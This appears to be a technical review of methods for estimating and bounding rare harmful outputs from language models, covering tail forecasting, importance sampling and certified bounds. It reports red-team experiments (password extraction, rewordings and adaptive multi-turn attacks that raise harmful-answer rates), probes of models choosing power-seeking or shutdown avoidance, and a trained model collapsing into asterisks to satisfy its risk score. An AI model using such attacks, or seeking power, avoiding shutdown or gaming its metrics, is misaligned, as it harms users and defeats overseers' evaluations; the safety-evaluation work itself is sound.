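| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 330) |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large for a safety decision. The errors also vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of these errors may matter little in practice, since a model's probability of giving one exact sentence can be so small that it would still be tiny if it were several orders of magnitude higher.

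In a summary for Anthropic's website, Jones and colleagues highlight a better result. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error for the worst query fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal baseline hardly improved. However, the results for the largest deployments come from few trials, because each question has only 100,000 queries, enough for just one deployment set of 50,000 or more.

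The Gumbel-tail method also made the dangerous error of underestimating the worst-query risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

To forecast behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues scored each query by the probability of a key term in the harmful sentence, given the words before it. They made forecasts only when fewer than one query in M was above the threshold, so the test would usually have contained none. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4 orders of magnitude, which suggests that much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test. A developer with only one test set cannot reduce the error this way.

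Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each query, or 500 when harmful answers were scarce, and measured the share that contained the key term. From tests of up to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest share for any query among up to 10,000 in deployment. Their average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest share seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about 3. When no test query reached 50% but some deployment query did, they correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

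Sampling limits the method in practice, since even 500 answers per query will usually include no example of a behaviour whose elicitation probability is one in 10,000. Estimating these probabilities with less computation would help, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its own estimates in the forecast.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when answers to ten questions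 were combined, such as by averaging. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open-ended situations.

Another experiment used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model that could write many attack queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

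### No confidence level

The extended line estimates the level that one query in n reaches. Even if this estimate were perfect, the worst of n queries would exceed it 63% of the time, just as a one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of appearing in a million uses. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator would have to extend the line to about 19.5 × n queries. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8.3% to 28%.

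That correction accounts only for random variation in which queries arrive in deployment. A 95% upper bound would also have to account for random variation in which queries were in the test, and for the possibility that the true tail is not straight.

In these experiments, 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low, so they would have held as upper bounds 66% of the time. Nothing guarantees the same share for another model or kind of harm. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would be too expensive. They argue that such a forecast would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but the plot would not show whether new kinds of query appear at larger scales.

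Williams and colleagues avoid extrapolation by using the rate of misbehavior in simulated conversations as their prediction for deployment. But direct counting loses resolution when the behavior is very rare, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. The Gumbel-tail method can give an estimate in that range, but it relies on an assumption that the test can't confirm.

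Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method after release. An operator could track the highest elicitation probability so far and refit the line as new queries arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and reveal some bends in the tail early, but the operator would have to keep sampling extra answers to users' queries.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast's error has three main parts: sampling noise, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test.

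Sampling noise would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. The riskiest of 999 test queries may be a one-in-300 query or a one-in-10,000 query, but the method always treats it as one in 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the noise for a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the sizes in one of their experiments. The typical error is as large as if an evaluator had misjudged the number of deployment queries by a factor of 25. Other methods that use the same ten scores, and whose forecasts shift and scale with those scores, could reduce this factor to about 10 at best.

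On a straight tail, the noise also pushes the forecast upward on average, partly because the method treats the riskiest test queries as slightly more common than they usually are. The method also fits rarity to score rather than the reverse, which makes the line rise faster whenever the points are scattered. For a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast equals the expected worst score among about 4.6 times as many queries as the evaluator planned for.

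This bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. It may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high when they were choosing between attack models, and why the excess grew for longer forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias exactly for a straight tail, but most of the scatter remains.

A straight-line forecast is too low if scores rise faster and faster as queries get rarer, and too high if the scores level off.

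The most dangerous part of the error comes from missing kinds of input. Suppose a share ε of all queries belongs to an especially risky kind. The probability that the kind is absent from M test queries but present among N deployment queries is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose one kind of query makes up one in 10,000. With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 deployment queries, there is a 90% chance that this kind is absent from the test but appears in deployment. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary queries, so the forecast describes the worst ordinary query. Evaluators can use their errors on earlier tests to correct the forecast only if the missing kind has about the same effect each time. That effect can vary widely, even between tests with the same ten highest scores, because the missing queries can be very different.

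A distribution shift can cause a similar error even when the test and deployment distributions look almost identical. Schwarzer and Niekum prove this by taking the test distribution and giving two queries in every N a much higher score. When N is large, standard measures of the distance between the two distributions barely change, but the score that one query in N reaches can rise by any amount.

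One of their experiments shows the effect of a shift that an evaluator might face. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a secret password in its instructions, and the queries were attempts to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest type of attempt and the deployment contained the other types, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 trials. The typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude.

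### Too low for all eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on queries that real people had written. They used 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behavior was beginning a reply with an offensive word from a fixed list. They tested six versions of Qwen3 and five of Gemma 3, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 44 test prompts to forecast the worst prompt in deployments of various sizes, and repeated each trial 200 times.

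For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. The table shows the median ratio, across trials, of the true worst-case probability to the forecast at each model's worst deployment size.

| Qwen3 model | Underestimate | Gemma 3 model | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 times | 270M | 55 times |
| 1.7B | 46 times | 1B | 5 times |
| 4B | 26 times | 4B | 34 times |
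| 8B | 26 times | 12B | 160 times |
| 14B | 28 times | 27B | 246 times |
| 32B | 19 times | | |

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Each figure in the table comes from a different deployment size, so the table is better evidence that the problem is common than of how the models rank.

A test of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest one Jones and colleagues used, so the results don't directly contradict theirs. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests that the direction of the error depends on the size of the test. They used a similar measure of offensive first words on Qwen3-0.6B and forecast the worst case for ten times as many prompts as they tested. The forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. They suspect the scores level off near a maximum, but their checks were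 inconclusive. Whatever the cause, an evaluator couldn't correct the forecast with a fixed safety margin learned at one test size.

### Training a model with a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum keep the forecasting method fixed and change the model, whereas forecasters usually take the model as given and try to improve the method. At each training step, they split a set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, compare the forecast with the actual scores, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. Training can reduce this difference by making the tail of the score distribution straighter or narrower, or by bringing the scores of rare, risky queries closer to the rest.

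The model can also make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk of ordinary queries raises the forecast and reduces the error. This happened in an early version of the password experiment, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore added a rule that stops training from directly raising a query's risk score. They also penalized changes to the model's ordinary behavior.

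The main password experiment used 33 passwords for training and 7 others for testing. About 0.3% of the queries were especially strong attacks that a computer search had optimized against the model, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold on average over ten runs, and the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. Three alternatives each reduced the squared error less than sixfold: correcting the original model's forecasts with a formula fitted to the training passwords, training the model directly to leak less, and doing both.

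The trained model's highest leak probability was about 10⁻⁴¹, roughly 40 orders of magnitude lower than before. At that level, a forecast 1,000 times too low would lead to the same decision as a perfect one. Training the model directly to leak less lowered the probability by a similar amount, so most of the safety benefit did not require the new method. But the new method changed the model less, and the model's replies to ordinary questions stayed normal much more often.

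The other main experiment used a program that moves across a small grid to reach a goal. About one layout in 650 was full of traps. The risk score was the program's regret, the difference between the best possible result on a layout and its own expected result. Training for forecastability reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it 15-fold. Training for forecastability did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum used the training data to correct both sets of forecasts. It then reduced the error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

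The researchers deliberately included rare, risky inputs in both experiments, and the training data contained examples of them. A developer could train in the same way against known kinds of attack. The results provide little evidence about kinds of input that are missing from both the training data and the test.

### When a low risk score stops meaning low risk

A risk score is useful because it measures something the evaluator cares about. Once developers train a model to have a low or predictable score, the model may achieve this without becoming safer, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn of this themselves.

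Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on the WildChat prompts improved the forecasts but broke the models. The forecasts improved in all 12 runs, by average factors of about 5 to 326 depending on model size. But on each of 256 ordinary prompts, the models' most likely first token was a pair of asterisks, and when the researchers sampled full replies from some of the models, most were strings of asterisks. A model like that almost never begins with an offensive word, so its worst case is easy to forecast.

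The penalty for changing the model did not prevent this because it compared the first token the models generated, while the risk score used the first token of the reply itself. For Qwen3, the first generated token opens a section of private reasoning. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

They then developed a gentler version that keeps each query's risk close to its original level and applies the penalty at the start of the reply. On the WildChat prompts, the new models answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, fell by a factor of only 1.8. For a developer who wants to keep the model otherwise unchanged, this smaller improvement is probably a more realistic guide than the 60-fold figure.

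The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could get a perfect score and still leak the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter version of the original model and as many from the trained versions. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came after the first token. The trained versions leaked it in none of the sampled replies.

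If the replies were independent, the exact 95% upper bound on the leak rate for this mix of prompts would be 0.037%. But the replies came from only 21 combinations of password and training run, and replies within a combination are likely to resemble each other. Counting each combination as one independent trial gives an upper bound of 13% on the chance that the same check would find a leak in a new combination.

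## Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers an evaluator needs to estimate a very small elicitation probability. The evaluator samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure to correct for how much more often it appears there than in real use. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate how often language models give harmful answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. But their estimates are not upper confidence bounds, and importance-sampling estimates can appear precise even when they are far too low.

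### Reweighting the answers

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a fixed query, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now take another distribution, q, that gives some probability to every harmful answer the original model can produce. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

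Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore draw answers from q, score each harmful one p(x)/q(x) and each harmless one 0, and take the average. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability.

Angell and colleagues sample answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. A language model computes a probability for each token it might write next, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer x gives the probability of the whole answer, which is p(x) for the original model and q(x) for the altered one.

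Suppose the original model can give two harmful answers, A and B, with a combined probability of one in 10,000:

| Answer | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Expected number in 500 altered samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| All harmless answers | 0.9999 | 0.8 | scored 0 | 400 |

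The weights add up to 50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 0.0001. The standard error is about 11% of this rate. Plain counting would need about 860,000 samples to be as precise, and 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

The best possible q would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so a single sample would be enough. Building this distribution requires already knowing that probability, so the evaluator uses the cross-entropy method to look for the closest available substitute. The evaluator draws answers from a mixture of candidate distributions, weights the harmful ones as before, and chooses the candidate that gives them the highest weighted average log-probability. This choice depends only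 on the harmful answers that happen to be sampled. Angell and colleagues ran the search on a tenth of their queries and used the chosen candidate for all of them.

### Results on 313 harmful requests

To get reference values, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five original models. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
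|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples each.

The importance-sampling estimates used 1,000 answers per request and generally agreed with the reference values. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 answers could be enough. The reduction in sample size is much smaller than in the worked example, probably because the weights of real answers vary by far more than a factor of four.

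The comparison left out requests whose 10,000 reference answers included no harmful one. Plain counting is least useful for these requests, so the agreement is weak evidence about very small probabilities. Leaving them out also biases the remaining reference values upward. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. If it does, its reference value is at least one in 10,000, or ten times the true probability, and a correct estimate would look too low.

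With estimates that needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much a request's wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of giving a harmful answer. One rewording made this about two million times higher, at 28%.

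The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the riskiest rewordings by plain sampling. They drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 100 requests. The original wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the riskiest rewording did so for 61%. Rewording therefore does affect the risk, although this check can't confirm a figure as small as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

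### Why the estimate is not an upper bound

For another request, the estimated probability for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but for one rewording it was 14%. An estimate of zero is not an upper bound, and a positive estimate can also be far too low.

We can add a third harmful answer, C, to the worked example. The original model gives it with probability 0.0009, which raises the true elicitation probability to 0.001. The altered model gives it only once in 100,000 samples. This could happen if the altered model usually complies at once and C begins as a refusal.

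The weight of C is 0.0009/0.00001, or 90. A test of 500 altered samples has a 99.5% chance of missing C. When it misses C, the estimate is still about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value, and the apparent standard error is still about 11% of the estimate. Adding two standard errors gives 0.00012, about an eighth of the true value. In the other 0.5% of tests, one appearance of C raises the estimate to about 0.18, which is 180 times too high. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare, large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

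Adding two standard errors to the estimate gives a plug-in bound, which fails here because the sample doesn't include the rare value that accounts for most of the variance. Chebyshev's inequality with an estimated variance fails for the same reason. Plain counting would have been safer in this example, since 500 samples from the original model have a 39% chance of including a harmful answer.

Weights can be heavy-tailed even if the altered model covers every kind of failure reasonably well. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 4, and an answer one standard deviation above the typical value has about 55 times the typical weight. A few answers can then determine the whole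 estimate. Conversations with several turns would make this worse, because the ratios multiply across turns as well.

An evaluator can look for heavy tails by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimating its shape parameter, k. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) cites a result by Vehtari and colleagues that the required sample size grows as exp(k/(1 − k)²). By this formula, the required sample is about 320 times larger at k = 0.7 than at k = 0.5, and 66 million times larger at k = 0.8. Above 0.7, a reliable estimate usually takes more samples than it is practical to draw. But this check uses only the weights in the sample, so it would not detect answer C unless C appeared there.

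A more common check is to keep sampling until the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved this check unreliable. For any tolerance, it is very likely to succeed by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. An evaluator with a very poor q would therefore probably stop about as early as one with a good q. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) similarly warns that, in safety tests of physical systems controlled by AI, importance sampling can give dangerous underestimates that no diagnostic reveals.

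### A valid bound with capped weights

A valid upper bound has to allow for failures that q almost never produces. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes such a bound in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The bound is for drones, autonomous ships and other systems that act in the physical world. One DNV researcher and three at Berkeley prove it in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026).

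Their method first searches a simulator for conditions likely to cause failures. The evaluator then draws a share α of the test cases from those conditions and the rest from the distribution of normal operation. Under this mixture, the probability of any test case is at least (1 − α) times its probability in normal operation, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). For example, if half the cases come from normal operation, no weight can exceed 2.

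This maximum makes the empirical Bernstein bound usable. If Z̄ is the average of the N weighted results, V̂ is their sample variance and δ is the accepted chance of error, the upper bound on the failure rate is

Z̄ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ) / N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − α)).

If the evaluator in the worked example drew half of the 500 answers from the original model, the weight of C would fall from 90 to about 2. The test would still miss C about 80% of the time, and when it did, the estimate would be too low. But the last term of the formula keeps the 95% bound at 3.4% or higher, above the true rate of 0.1%.

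That safety makes the bound loose for rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term is always above 8.6/N, while the exact bound from N ordinary samples with no failures is about 3/N. So the importance-sampling bound can never be lower than the exact bound from an ordinary test of the same size that finds no failures. It is useful when failures are common enough that an ordinary test would find many of them.

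A better formula could narrow this gap but not reverse it. If the search missed a failure region completely, only the (1 − α)N cases from normal operation could reveal it. Even if all of those pass, they cannot rule out a region with probability below about 3/((1 − α)N) at 95% confidence. To claim a lower failure rate, the evaluator would need outside knowledge of where failures can occur.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems. In one, a quadrotor drone had to stay within a range of heights and failed in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for the exact bound from ordinary sampling. The search had missed some failures, but the mixture kept the bound valid. The other system was a car braking behind another car, with a failure rate of about 0.85%. There, the bound's distance from the true rate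 shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the exact bound.

Neither failure rate is low by the standards of catastrophic risk. If the drone failed once in a million runs, the last term alone would put the bound from the same test at about 40 per million. The exact bound after one failure in a million ordinary runs would be about 17 per million.

Angell and colleagues' method can also mix in the original model, but at each token instead of once per answer. If the two models are mixed equally, the largest possible weight doubles with every token and reaches about a million after 20 tokens. Drawing half of the complete answers from the original model would cap the weights at 2, but the resulting bound would have the same limits for rare failures as DNV's.

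The evaluator must also know how likely each test case is in normal use. Evaluators can calculate this for a model's answers, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular query. DNV adds that the guarantee depends on how well the simulator and the assumed operating conditions match reality.

### Arithmetic errors that cluster

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unknown query probabilities by defining the distribution themselves. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000. They varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, treating every combination as equally likely. Each model answered each question several times, and its final answer was the majority vote.

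The errors clustered around particular numbers. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's mistakes came from questions containing the fraction 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's mistakes came from questions containing the number 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such patterns. In each round, they drew questions from the current distribution, kept the ones the model got wrong and weighted them to correct for the sampling. They calculated how often each name or number appeared among the weighted errors and moved the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward those frequencies. After ten rounds, they added some uniformly drawn questions, which kept the weights bounded.

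The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the template with the number 35. With the same mixing share and the largest number of votes for each model, the second-largest saving was a factor of 17, and the median over 17 model-template pairs was 4.6. Savings were small when errors were spread over many kinds of question.

Kim and colleagues' 99% confidence intervals use the sample variance and assume the estimate follows a bell curve, so they are not distribution-free. They checked the intervals by repeating each test 100 times, and reported only settings where 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the true rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate could not discard the bad settings this way. The check is also lenient, since a method whose intervals contain the true rate only 97% of the time would pass it 42% of the time.

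When a model made no errors on a template in a million draws, Kim and colleagues used the exact binomial interval, which has an upper limit of 5.3 errors per million. That limit meets the five-nines standard, but ordinary sampling would have given the same result. The draws also came from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per question, so they measure the failure rate of that set more precisely than the failure rate of the model.

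### When nobody can find a failure

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave an early formal treatment of this problem for language models, which they called low-probability estimation. They estimated how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

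Importance sampling did better than the alternative, which was to fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs and extrapolate to the rare token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it does not require finding an input that produces the token, whereas importance sampling fails when that search fails. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

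Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without needing an altered version. They periodically shift samples toward partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. This makes estimation more efficient, but a failure that begins like an ordinary refusal could still get few samples.

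Comparing such methods requires deciding how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens. They avoided infinite penalties by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

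*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best method depended on that choice. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized roughly equally, a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps performed best overall. When underestimates were penalized much more, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate, performed best. That tendency is useful for a cautious evaluator, but the method's estimates are still not upper bounds with a known confidence level.

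### Lower bounds without sampling error

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on a query's elicitation probability. They search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model gives them. If an answer's opening words are already harmful, they add the probability of the opening, which covers every possible continuation. Since no two of the counted answers can occur at once, their total probability cannot exceed the true elicitation probability. A biased search does not invalidate the bound, because missing a harmful answer only makes it looser.

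In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about making an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answer, and the exact 95% interval ran from zero to 5.2%. The search proved that the probability was at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. With Phi-4 and a similar question, the interval extended to about 26%, which corresponds to only 12 harmless answers.

If a regulator allowed a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ of a harmful answer to such a query, the result for Llama-3.2-3B would prove that the model exceeds the limit. But a lower bound under the limit does not show that a model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. For Phi-4, the search found no harmful answers at the least random setting and gave a lower bound of zero, which holds for any model.

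Even a refutation depends on the judge's accuracy. In these two experiments, the judge flagged any answer containing one of three chemical names, so it would have counted a warning that mentioned one as harmful. Such false alarms can push a lower bound above the true probability of harm.

The same approach could in principle give an upper bound with no sampling error. The evaluator would add up the probabilities of complete answers they had found harmless, then subtract the total from 1. For the bound to be below one in a million, those answers would need a total probability above 99.9999% for that query.

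## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker looks for inputs that random testing rarely or never produces. An evaluator can include attackers in the tested distribution, but the bound then covers only attackers who behave like those in that distribution. Alternatively, a developer can build the system so that a bound holds for every possible prompt. This has worked only for systems with a narrow task, and only for one answer at a time.

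### A distribution of hostile conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker. Its framework, C3LLM, bounds the probability that a random conversation with a hostile user leads to a catastrophic answer.

The study used 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological dangers and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote related but milder questions, and the study kept 100 of them. A conversation consists of five different questions from one request's pool, which allows about 9 billion sequences per request. A conversation counts as a failure if GPT-4o judges that any of the five answers reveals what the original request was after.

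Wang and colleagues defined four distributions over these sequences. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Two link questions that are similar in meaning, and one of these also controls how the conversation ends. In the fourth, the adaptive distribution, the odds for the next question depend on whether the model refused the last one. Answers within a conversation influence each other, but the bound still holds because each conversation counts as one trial, just as Kaur counts a whole red-team campaign as one trial.

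For each request and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations and computed an exact two-sided 95% interval. For each model, the table shows the median interval across requests under the distribution that gave the highest result. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
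| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1% to 33.7% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% to 48.8% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4% to 82.1% | 65.2% to 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4% to 82.1% | 72.1% to 93.5% |

The lower ends of these intervals are more useful than the upper ends because they show that several models fail often against even a simple simulated attacker. Even 50 conversations without a failure give an upper end of 7.1%, which is too high to show that any model is safe. Lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 failure-free conversations for each request and distribution. The study also produced about 1,600 intervals, so up to about 80 could miss the true rate.

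Fixed lists of prompts made failures look rarer. In 157 of 160 cybercrime cases, the lower bound on DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was more than five percentage points above its failure rate on the same questions asked one at a time. The bound exceeded the rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22 cases. Wang and colleagues caution that these comparisons are rough.

The results depend heavily on the distribution. For cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and occasional jailbreaks, but 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive distribution. For chemical and biological requests, DeepSeek-R1's interval was higher with random questions (55% to 82%) than with adaptive ones (21% to 49%). Longer conversations also tended to raise the bounds for three of the five models tested on one request.

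A certificate from C3LLM therefore does not cover an attacker who writes a new question, keeps talking after the fifth answer or chooses questions by another rule. Wang and colleagues note that evaluators can add other distributions to the framework. But each added distribution needs its own test, and an attacker can still do something that none of them includes.

### How far a bound stretches

A bound from one distribution does limit the failure rate under another if the two are close enough. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in the test, D(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) its elicitation probability. Suppose no input is more than G times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that D(x) ≤ G × P(x) for every x. Then

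Σ D(x) f(x) ≤ G × Σ P(x) f(x).

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the sum on the right is the tested rate. If the tested rate is at most 10⁻⁴ and G is 1,000, the deployed rate is at most 10%. An attacker can reach this limit if one test input in 10,000 always fails and the rest never do, because making the failing inputs 1,000 times as common produces a failure rate of exactly 10%.

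If G is 1,000, multiplying a 95% upper bound on the tested failure rate by 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound on the deployed rate. To certify a deployed rate of one in a million, the evaluator would then need to show a tested rate of one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. The evaluator has to get G from knowledge about users, because test results contain no information about who will use the system.

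G is enormous when an attacker can choose any input. If a test draws five-question sequences uniformly from C3LLM's pool, each sequence has a probability of about one in 9 billion. An attacker who always uses the worst sequence makes it about 9 billion times as common as in the test. Random testing would need about 27 billion clean conversations before the bound on the failure rate under this attacker dropped below 100%.

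If deployment includes inputs that the test could never draw, no finite G exists and the test alone gives no bound. An evaluator who can limit the share of such inputs to s can still bound the deployment failure rate by s + G × p, where p is the bound on the tested rate and G applies to all other inputs. This formula counts every untestable input as a failure, so if s is 1%, the bound stays above 1% however long the test runs.

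Retries raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability at most 10%, whatever happened on earlier attempts. An attacker who tries 22 times could still have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If a model is tested in 50 conversations and never fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%. If that were the true rate, 50 new conversations from the same distribution would produce at least one failure with 95% probability.

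G can also rise suddenly if an attacker finds an input that works and shares it.

### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, limit a ratio of probabilities too, but they apply the limit to the system's answers instead of its inputs. Their method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow job, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions. It combines a capable general model, L, with a small model, S, trained only on text about the permitted topic. The system handles a prompt x as follows:

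1. L drafts an answer y, which it had probability L(y|x) of producing.
2. S computes its own probability for the same answer, S(y), without seeing the prompt.
3. The system returns the answer if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × S(y), where N is the answer's length in tokens and k is a setting that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise L drafts another answer. After T rejected drafts, the system declines to answer.

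To derive the bound, take any particular answer y. If it fails the check for prompt x, the system never returns it. If it passes, L produces it with probability at most 2^(kN) × S(y) on each attempt. There are at most T attempts, so

P(system returns y, given x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × S(y).

The right side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimized against the system. It requires no sample of attacks.

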